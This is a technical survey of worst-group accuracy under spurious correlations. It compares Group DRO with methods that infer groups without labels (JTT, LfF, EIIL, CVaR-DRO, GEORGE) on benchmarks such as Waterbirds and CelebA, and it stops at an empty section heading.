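# Worst-group accuracy without group labels: how far inferred groups fall short of annotated ones

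## Groups, worst-group accuracy and who has the labels

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a few classes. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the percentage of test examples it classifies correctly. A classifier with a high average can still be wrong often on a small part of the data, and some machine learning researchers try to raise accuracy on that part. Some of their methods need annotators to mark which part of the data every training example belongs to. This is expensive, so other methods infer the parts from the data. How much accuracy is lost by inferring them depends a good deal on what researchers compare the results with, and on whether they still use some annotations.

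The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

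When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet50) in the ordinary way, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report accuracy on all four groups for a network whose settings they tuned for worst-group accuracy: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The average was again 97.3%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still average 98.8% if each group is weighted by its share of that set.

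Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set contains as many waterbirds on land as on water, and likewise for landbirds, so that it has enough of the rare images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set so that the average reflects the training data. With equal weights, the four scores from Liu and colleagues average 85.4%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, drop the training-set weights because some of their experiments remove whole groups from training. They report 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst group for ordinary training.

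Other recent papers find the same pattern, though their figures vary widely. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 97.3% on average and 62.6% on the worst group, and *SAGE* (2026) reports 90.8% and 73.2%. Large pretrained models, used without any training on Waterbirds, also do much worse on some groups than on others. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, scored 86.5% and 70.6%, even though they had prompted it to ignore the background. Presumably neither model learned this weakness from the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, so the correlation in that training set cannot fully explain their results.

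### Attributes, groups and environments

An *attribute* is a property of an example other than its class. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background. On most of these benchmarks, a *group* is one combination of class and attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, from two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. *Worst-group accuracy* is test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A *spurious correlation* exists when an attribute predicts the class in the training data but not in the test data.

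*Subpopulation shift* is the more general term. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the training and test data as mixtures of the same groups, with proportions $\alpha_g$ in training and $\beta_g$ in test. The shift is the change from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and a group's training share can be zero. They distinguish four basic kinds of shift. One is spurious correlation. In attribute imbalance and class imbalance, some attribute values or classes are much rarer than others in training but not in the test data. In attribute generalization, the test data contain attribute values, or combinations of attribute and class, that were absent from training. Yang and colleagues find all of these except attribute generalization in Waterbirds.

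An *environment* is a subset of the data in which the link between attribute and class differs from that in other subsets. When nobody has labelled the attribute, methods typically split the training set into two environments and form one group for each combination of environment and known class, as Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) do in *Discovering Environments with XRM*.

On Waterbirds, a perfect split of this kind would put birds on their usual background in one environment and birds on the unusual background in the other. The second environment would contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The environments would not correspond to "water" and "land", but dividing each by class label would produce the four annotated groups, even though the method had no background labels. An imperfect split leaves some waterbirds on land grouped with the waterbirds on water,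 and the next training method then uses these mixed groups.

### Two training objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction for input $x_i$ moves away from the correct class $y_i$:

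$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Groups do not appear in this formula, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 56 of its 4,795 terms. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) replaces the overall average with the average of the worst group. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $g_i$ is the group of example $i$, the objective is

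$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this from the broader aim of keeping expected loss low under every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the largest of them. The worst mixture therefore consists of the worst group alone, and minimizing the largest group loss is enough. Computing that loss requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model does not need one for a new image.

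The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's current loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It updates the model with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. A group with high loss therefore counts for more in the updates until its loss falls. An earlier algorithm, which switched at every step to the group with the highest average loss, was less stable. Adjusting the weights gradually takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

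The objective alone is not enough, however, because a network with enough parameters can fit every training image. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the average and the maximum are both near zero too. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Group DRO did better than ERM only with strong regularization, i.e. a heavy penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. On Waterbirds, adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss raised worst-group accuracy further, from 84.6% to 90.5%, by pushing the model to fit small groups more closely.

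After a search over such settings in 2019, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds (63.7% for ERM), 88.9% on CelebA (47.8%) and 77.7% on the sentence dataset MultiNLI (66.4%). Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The search used group labels, since Sagawa and colleagues picked the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

### The four standard datasets

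Most comparisons use Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, though researchers disagree about how well these four datasets represent failures in practice. The counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), with the names of the Waterbirds groups corrected.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples per group |
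|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795 images) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on water 1,057; waterbird on land 56 |
| CelebA (162,770 images) | Blond or not blond | Female or male | Not blond, female 71,629; not blond, male 66,874; blond, female 22,880; blond, male 1,387 |
| MultiNLI (206,175 sentence pairs) | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | Without negation: contradiction 57,498, entailment 67,376, neutral 66,630. With negation: contradiction 11,158, entailment 1,521, neutral 1,992 |
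| CivilComments, coarse version (269,038 comments) | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | Not toxic: identity 90,337, no identity 148,186. Toxic: identity 17,784, no identity 12,731 |

The error corrected here has spread to several papers. Idrissi and colleagues list the 56 under landbirds on water and the 3,498 under waterbirds on water, swapping both the bird names and the background names. Pezeshki and colleagues also describe a majority of waterbirds on water (73%) and a minority of landbirds on water (1%), and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swapped table. The 95% correlation holds under both versions, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

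But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the 56 are waterbirds on land, and accuracies from Liu and colleagues independently support this. Weighted by the counts under the original names, their four scores average 97.3%, the figure they report. Under the swapped names, the average would be 95.8%. The mistake should not affect anyone's worst-group accuracy, since renaming the groups doesn't change the lowest of the four numbers. However, remarks about "landbirds on water" in the affected papers probably refer to waterbirds on land.

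Nobody constructed the correlation in CelebA, unlike the one in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so being female is weak evidence of blond hair, while being male is strong evidence against it. This fits the pattern of ERM's errors in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where it correctly classified 95.1% of non-blond women but 47.2% of blond men.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Only 7% of pairs have a negation word, but 76% of those are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. The three classes are nearly equal in size, unlike those in the other datasets. The worst group need not be the smallest. Liu and colleagues found that ERM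 had its lowest accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word (67.9%) and did better on entailments with one (80.4%), which are a smaller group.

CivilComments has the least tidy groups of the four datasets. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, marks each online comment for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Group DRO has full access to the labels but cannot use overlapping groups directly, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the four coarser groups in the table and tested it on the 16.

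The worst group also varies between models. Liu and colleagues' ERM model was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians (57.4%), while *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. Yang and colleagues list 148,304 training comments and Idrissi and colleagues list 269,038, so their CivilComments scores are not strictly comparable.

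### Who has the labels

Each benchmark has a training set and a validation set. Researchers train many versions of a model with different settings and stopping points, then keep the one that does best on the validation set, a step called model selection. Group labels can therefore be used at two stages, training and model selection, and Yang and colleagues distinguish three labelling regimes by where the labels are available.

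- **Labels in training and validation.** This is the regime of Group DRO. Annotators label the attribute of every example.
- **Labels in validation only.** Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, belongs here. It trains without group labels but selects its settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. The validation sets of the four benchmarks are 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets, which is where the saving comes from.
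- **Labels in neither.** XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, infers environments for the training and the validation data alike. In this regime Yang and colleagues let methods that require groups use the classes instead.

Papers often use "label-free" to refer to training only, so the term covers methods from both of the last two regimes. The middle regime is also ambiguous, because some methods train on the labelled validation data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) uses separate symbols for labels used for tuning and early stopping and labels used for training. DFR, for example, trains a network normally and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It needs no group labels in the training set itself, but *SAGE* lists it with Group DRO under methods that have labels in both sets. In that comparison,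 DFR reaches 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and Group DRO reaches 89.9%.

The validation labels on Waterbirds are also unusually informative. *ExMap* (2024) notes that the validation and test sets are more balanced than the training set. Of the 1,199 validation images, 133 show waterbirds on land, according to *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026); at the training set's proportions, about 14 would. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to make comparisons between methods more stable, and warned that selection would be harder and noisier with the skewed validation data usually available. Waterbirds results from the validation-only regime may therefore somewhat overstate how well the methods perform.

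None of the three regimes covers the test set, where group labels are still necessary because measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, uses no human group labels before testing, but they still compute every test score with the human annotations. A developer with no annotations could train a model with XRM but could not measure its worst-group accuracy.

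### Two measures of the gap

The simplest measure of what a method loses by guessing is a difference in points: the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO with annotated groups, minus that of the method. Many papers instead report the share of the gap that a method closes, starting from ERM:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{ERM}}{\text{Group DRO} - \text{ERM}}$$

In Liu and colleagues' 2021 results for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for JTT and 91.4% for Group DRO. JTT closed 14.1 of the 18.8 points between ERM and Group DRO, or 75%, leaving a gap of 4.7 points. The paper's headline figure is also 75%, but that is an average over four datasets, where the share closed ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

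The share is sensitive to the quality of the ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison, also in 2021, and obtained 85.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, 85.6% for JTT and 87.1% for Group DRO. The gap between JTT and Group DRO shrank from 4.7 points to 1.5, yet the share JTT closes dropped from 75% to 6%, mostly because ERM gained 13 points. Tuning is a likely reason for that gain, since Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and regularization for ERM on this dataset, whereas Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings. A large share closed can therefore mean that a method is good or that its baseline was weak, so it helps to check the three underlying accuracies before drawing conclusions.

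The share can also be negative or exceed 100%. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues measured 75.6% for JTT and 79.7% for ERM, which makes the share negative. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues report 88.1% for Group DRO with XRM's inferred groups and 86.5% with the annotated ones, which makes the share 108%.

Differences of this size may be noise, because worst-group accuracy is measured on few test images. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report that the limited number of test images alone gives worst-group accuracy a standard deviation of 2.3 points for Group DRO and 3.7 points for ERM. Retraining adds more variation. Over five runs on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points for Group DRO, more than twice the 1.5-point gap between Group DRO and JTT.

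## How methods guess the groups from a model's mistakes

An ordinary network misclassifies Waterbirds images far more often when the background is unusual, so its mistakes can help identify the groups even when nobody has labelled the backgrounds. Most label-free methods use these mistakes in two stages. They first train a model that relies heavily on an easy attribute, such as the background, and treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority groups. They then train another model that gives those examples more weight. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common strategy for training without group labels, and its own method follows it too.

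The ideal first-stage model would classify every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. An ordinary network classifies too many minority examples correctly. If it recognizes 60% of the waterbirds on land, its errors reveal only the other 40%. Researchers therefore weaken the model, and Pezeshki and colleagues see how they do so as the main difference between the methods. Some stop training after a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data), some use a small network or heavy regularization, and some change the loss so that easy examples count for more.

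### The misleading feature has to come first

These methods assume that a network learns the misleading feature before the one that defines the class. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested when this happens, using images of handwritten digits coloured so that colour matched digit in 99% of the training set. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on test images without this correlation, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated images. A network trained to recognize the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading attribute, scored 99.97%. The correlation hurt accuracy only when the misleading attribute was the easier one to learn. In that case, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later, a delay that the two-stage methods exploit.

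Theoretical support for the assumption is recent and covers only simplified models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a model learns the spurious feature faster than the genuine one at the start of training if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and genuine features and $\alpha$ reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the class. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the spurious feature comes to dominate in a network that learns a simple logical function, provided the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. The same paper describes the premise of Just Train Twice as highly nontrivial and still without theoretical justification.

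The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the network's parameters, also matters. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), stochastic gradient descent (SGD) concentrates on the dominant feature first, whereas the newer Muon learns features more evenly. The mistakes of a first stage trained with Muon would probably be less useful for guessing the groups.

The recipe makes the model worse when the easy feature is the right one, as it sometimes is. Pezeshki and colleagues describe two versions of the coloured-digit task whose pooled training data are indistinguishable. At test time, the digit's shape still predicts the class in one version, while its colour does in the other. No method can determine from the training data alone which version it is being used on, so somebody has to decide that the fast-learned feature is the one to distrust.

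### Just Train Twice

The simplest version of the recipe is Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues. It trains an *identification model* $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ by ERM for $T$ epochs and collects every training example that this model misclassifies into an *error set*:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

It then trains a final model from the start, with the loss on the error set multiplied by an upweighting factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$:

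$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each epoch of the final training includes every error-set example $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, the method reduces to ERM. The final training uses no group labels, and the error set contains examples from both classes and all backgrounds.

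### A worked example on Waterbirds

In the training set, landbirds appear on land about 19 times as often as on water (3,498 images to 184), and the ratio is about the same for waterbirds on water and on land (1,057 to 56). If the error set contained exactly the 240 minority images, weighting them 19 times as heavily would make the two backgrounds about equally common within each class. Real error sets miss some minority images and include some majority ones. The table below shows three first-stage models, with error rates invented for illustration.

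| Images misclassified | Training images | Well-timed stop | Stopped too early | Stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 35 (1%) | 350 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 53 (5%) | 317 (30%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 110 (60%) | 138 (75%) | 9 (5%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 45 (80%) | 50 (90%) | 6 (10%) |
| Size of error set | | 243 | 855 | 20 |
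| Minority images in error set | | 64% | 22% | 75% |

With the well-timed stop, 45 waterbirds on land enter the error set and 11 do not, so the group counts as 45 × 19 + 11 = 866 images in the final training. Repeating this for every group gives the new proportions. The last two rows show how well the background still predicts the class. If it didn't predict the class at all, waterbirds would be equally common on both backgrounds.

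| Share of data after upweighting by 19 | Original data | Perfect error set | Well-timed stop | Stopped too early | Stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 45.0% | 48.5% | 67.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 21.9% | 33.5% | 22.3% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 23.6% | 13.2% | 6.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
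| Waterbirds among images on water | 85% | 23% | 48% | 72% | 77% |
| Waterbirds among images on land | 2% | 23% | 17% | 9% | 4% |

Stopping at the right time weakens the correlation considerably but doesn't remove it at this factor. A factor of about 80 would remove it, making waterbirds about 37% of the images on either background. The best factor therefore depends on the error set, and $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ have to be tuned together.

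Stopping too early causes *dilution*. The model has not yet learned the background well and makes many mistakes on the majority groups, which are so large that even at low error rates their mistakes outnumber those on the minority groups. The error set contains more minority images than with the well-timed stop (188 instead of 155), but it also contains 667 majority images. No upweighting factor can fix this, because even if the final model trained on the error set alone, waterbirds would be 70% of the images on water and 12.5% of those on land. In the extreme case where the model classifies every image as a landbird, the error set would be all 1,113 waterbirds, 95% of them on water, and upweighting them would correct only the class imbalance.

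Stopping too late causes the opposite problem. By then the model has memorized most of the minority images, so they drop out of the error set even though the model has learned nothing from them that carries over to new images. The 20 images that remain are mostly from the minority, but the final training would have to repeat each one about 450 times to balance the backgrounds, and a large network could memorize them too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found this kind of memorization. Its models often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups, while worst-group accuracy on unseen data was below 10% in several cases.

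Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise report that earlier environment-discovery methods peak at 79% on Waterbirds if the first stage stops at exactly the right moment, and fall to 68% without early stopping.

### What real error sets contain

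Liu and colleagues used the group labels afterwards to inspect JTT's error sets. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (its *recall*), and these made up 19.1% of the set (its *precision*). Their figures imply an error set of about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the supposed minority examples were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

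Removing these extra images, the waterbirds on water, from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The worked example suggests why. At the tuned factor of 100, waterbirds make up about 68% of the upweighted images on water and 56% of those on land, so the background reveals little about the type of bird. Without the extra images, the shares become 13% and 56%, so a water background becomes evidence against a waterbird. A smaller factor might have avoided this, but Liu and colleagues kept the factor fixed in that experiment.

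Worst-group accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the error set, and hardly at all on which images represent each group. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

The guesses were imprecise on the other datasets. Recall for the worst group was 94.7% on CelebA, 96.9% on CivilComments and 67.1% on MultiNLI, but precision was only 9.4%, 7.8% and 2.2%. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as frequent in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. Given the class sizes, roughly 96% of the set was therefore toxic. JTT did little more there than upweight the rarer class, which doesn't require a first model.

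Low precision may be tolerable. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), a different detector flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are minority images, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. According to the paper, recall matters more than precision because upweighting a majority image the model already classifies correctly does little harm. This evidence comes from one dataset and one training run, and the too-early stop above shows that precision can be too low.

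Large pretrained models can improve the guesses. Zhu and colleagues remove the directions that correspond to the class names from CLIP image features before training the first-stage classifier, so it has to rely on what is left, including the background. On Waterbirds, their method identified the worst group with 44.3% precision and 80.4% recall, compared with 24.1% and 78.6% for JTT with the same features.

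Wrong class labels dilute the error set, and collecting the errors at a better time cannot fix this. If annotators had mislabelled 5% of Waterbirds at random, about 228 majority images would carry the wrong class, nearly as many as there are minority images. A good first-stage model predicts the true class for these images, so they are counted as errors and enter the error set. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that noisy majority examples then dominate the set. Losses designed to resist label noise don't help, because they train the model to predict the true class, which still counts as an error when the label is wrong.

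### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure (LfF), predates JTT and has no separate first stage. It trains two networks at the same time, a biased one $f_B$ and a debiased one $f_D$, and updates both on every batch of examples. The biased network minimizes the *generalized cross-entropy*:

$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. Its gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, an example that the network already gets right with 90% probability keeps 95% of its influence, while an example at 10% keeps 32%. The network therefore concentrates on what it finds easy and neglects the exceptions, for as long as training lasts.

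The debiased network minimizes ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with each example weighted by its *relative difficulty*:

$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

Suppose the debiased network gives the correct class a probability of 50% on two images, a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. If the biased network gives it 99% on the first and 10% on the second, the images' weights are 0.01 and 0.77. An example's weight depends on how wrong the biased network is, not just whether it is wrong. The weights also change continually, whereas JTT fixes its error set once.

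The biased network needs the generalized cross-entropy loss. On the coloured digits, Nam and colleagues obtained 74.0% with it and 49.9% with ordinary cross-entropy, which was no better than training without any correction. With ordinary cross-entropy, the biased network also learns part of the digit's shape, so its losses no longer distinguish the exceptions from the other examples. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports that generalized cross-entropy only partly solves this problem, because even a few exceptions in the training data can disturb the biased network. It proposes detecting likely exceptions with a briefly trained model and discarding them before training $f_B$.

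In the 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues, LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds, between ERM and JTT. They think alternating updates between two networks tends to make training less stable.

### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), replace the split into right and wrong answers with a search for the most revealing split. They take a trained reference model $\Phi$, keep it fixed, and give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The search chooses these probabilities to maximize

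$$\Big\lVert \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \Big[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\, \ell_i(w\,\Phi) \Big]_{w=1} \Big\rVert$$

Here $\ell_i(w\,\Phi)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the model's outputs are multiplied by $w$. The derivative at $w = 1$ measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the model became more or less confident. The expression is the penalty from invariant risk minimization, a training method that keeps it small, whereas EIIL splits the examples into environments that make it as large as possible. For a model that relies on the background, the penalty is large when one environment contains the birds on their usual background, where more confidence would lower the loss, and the other contains the exceptions, where less confidence would.

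A second method then trains on the inferred environments. Creager and colleagues used Group DRO for this step and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the annotated groups. A partly trained reference model gave better environments than a fully trained one, probably because it still relied mostly on the background. In a test with coloured digits, they reduced the share of wrong labels until shape predicted the class better than colour. ERM then learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed because the reference model's behaviour no longer revealed anything about colour.

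### Minimizing the loss of the worst fraction

Another approach does without groups and without a first model. CVaR-DRO minimizes the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it in two equivalent forms, here with $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$:

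$$\sup_{q \in \Delta^N} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \;:\; q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N} \Big\} = \inf_{\eta} \Big\{ \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^N (\ell_i(\theta) - \eta)_+ + \eta \Big\}$$

On the left, an imagined adversary distributes weights $q_i$ that sum to one, with a cap on each. It does the most harm by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until no weight is left. On the right, $\eta$ is a threshold, and only losses above it count. Training only requires applying the left-hand form to each small batch. Levy and colleagues prove that the error this introduces shrinks as batches grow, and in their experiments it was already negligible with batches of 10.

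If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the objective is an upper bound on the average loss of every group, so lowering it lowers the bound for all of them. But the bound also applies to every other subset of that size, including arbitrary collections of hard images. On Waterbirds, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the data, but Liu and colleagues selected $\alpha = 0.2$ by tuning. That fraction is 959 images, of which at most 6% can be waterbirds on land.

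The set also changes during training, because high-loss examples leave the worst fraction once the model improves on them, and others take their place. At some points in training on Waterbirds, the worst fraction contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed error set held nearly 90% of them throughout. Training on the changing set gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%, about 3 points above ERM. To test whether the changes lowered accuracy, Liu and colleagues had JTT recompute its error set during the final training. Only frequent updates seem to be harmful, since recomputing every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, while recomputing every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly more than the 86.7% of the fixed set.

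### Clustering features instead of mistakes

GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), looks for groups in the features that a network computes just before its output. It trains a network by ERM, reduces these features to fewer dimensions, clusters them separately within each class and runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. The reasoning is that a network can treat two groups of the same class differently only if their features differ, so a group with low accuracy should be at least partly separable. Standard clustering tended to miss small groups, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and keeps those that a measure of cluster separation supports. On Waterbirds, the best-matching cluster reached 91% recall and 19% precision for waterbirds on land, much like JTT's error set, and worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2%.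 On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to only 53.7%. Clustering features from a large pretrained network instead raised it to 87.3%, but made results worse on the paper's other datasets.

### What has to be tuned

Each method adds its own settings to the usual ones such as learning rate, regularization and stopping point. Liu and colleagues selected the Waterbirds values for JTT, LfF and CVaR-DRO in 2021.

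| Method | Additional settings | Value on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Epochs $T$ of the identification model; factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ | 60; 100 |
| LfF | Exponent $q$ of the biased network's loss | 0.5 |
| EIIL | Training length of the reference model; settings of the environment search; settings of the second method | Partly trained reference model |
| CVaR-DRO | Fraction $\alpha$ | 0.2 |
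| GEORGE | Features to cluster; number of clusters; settings of Group DRO | Features from ERM; number of clusters chosen automatically |

Good settings for one dataset do not carry over to another. JTT's best settings were 1 epoch and an upweighting factor of 50 on CelebA, and 2 epochs and a factor of 6 on both text datasets. Dataset size explains part of the difference, since 60 epochs on Waterbirds cover about 288,000 images and a single epoch on CelebA covers 163,000. On the text datasets, tuning also led to different optimizers for the two stages, SGD for the identification model and AdamW for the final one. This fits the idea that SGD favours the dominant feature.

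The first stage's own metrics don't show when to stop training. Training loss keeps falling while the error set goes from diluted to useful to nearly empty, and average validation accuracy favors models that do well on the majority groups. Liu and colleagues therefore needed group labels in the validation data to tune JTT, LfF and CVaR-DRO. Pezeshki and colleagues object that relying on annotated validation data defeats the purpose of discovering environments. GEORGE avoids this by using accuracy on its worst cluster instead.

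## Simple balancing against specialised methods

On CivilComments, JTT did little more than upweight the rarer class, which requires only class labels. Liu and colleagues note as a caveat that balancing the classes does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset. Later in 2021, Idrissi and colleagues tested simple balancing on all four standard datasets and found that sampling the classes at equal rates outperformed JTT on average.

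### Four ways to balance a training set

A developer can balance classes or groups, either by discarding examples or by changing how often training uses them. Idrissi and colleagues tested all four combinations. In their abbreviations, Y stands for the class and G for the group.

| | Balance the classes | Balance the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling: discard random examples once, before training, until every class or group is as small as the smallest | SUBY | SUBG |
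| Reweighting: keep all examples, but draw them so that every class or group appears equally often on average | RWY | RWG |

SUBY and RWY need only class labels, while SUBG and RWG need a group label for every training example. None of the four adds a setting to the ones ERM already has: the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the batch size and the stopping point.

Subsampling can discard most of the data. These are the numbers of examples that remain, calculated from the group counts:

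| Dataset | Full training set | After SUBY | After SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 (46%) | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 (30%) | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 (99.9%) | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 (23%) | 50,924 (19%) |

The three classes in MultiNLI are so close in size that SUBY drops only 309 sentence pairs. SUBY, RWY and ERM are therefore practically the same on that dataset.

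### Seven methods with the same tuning budget

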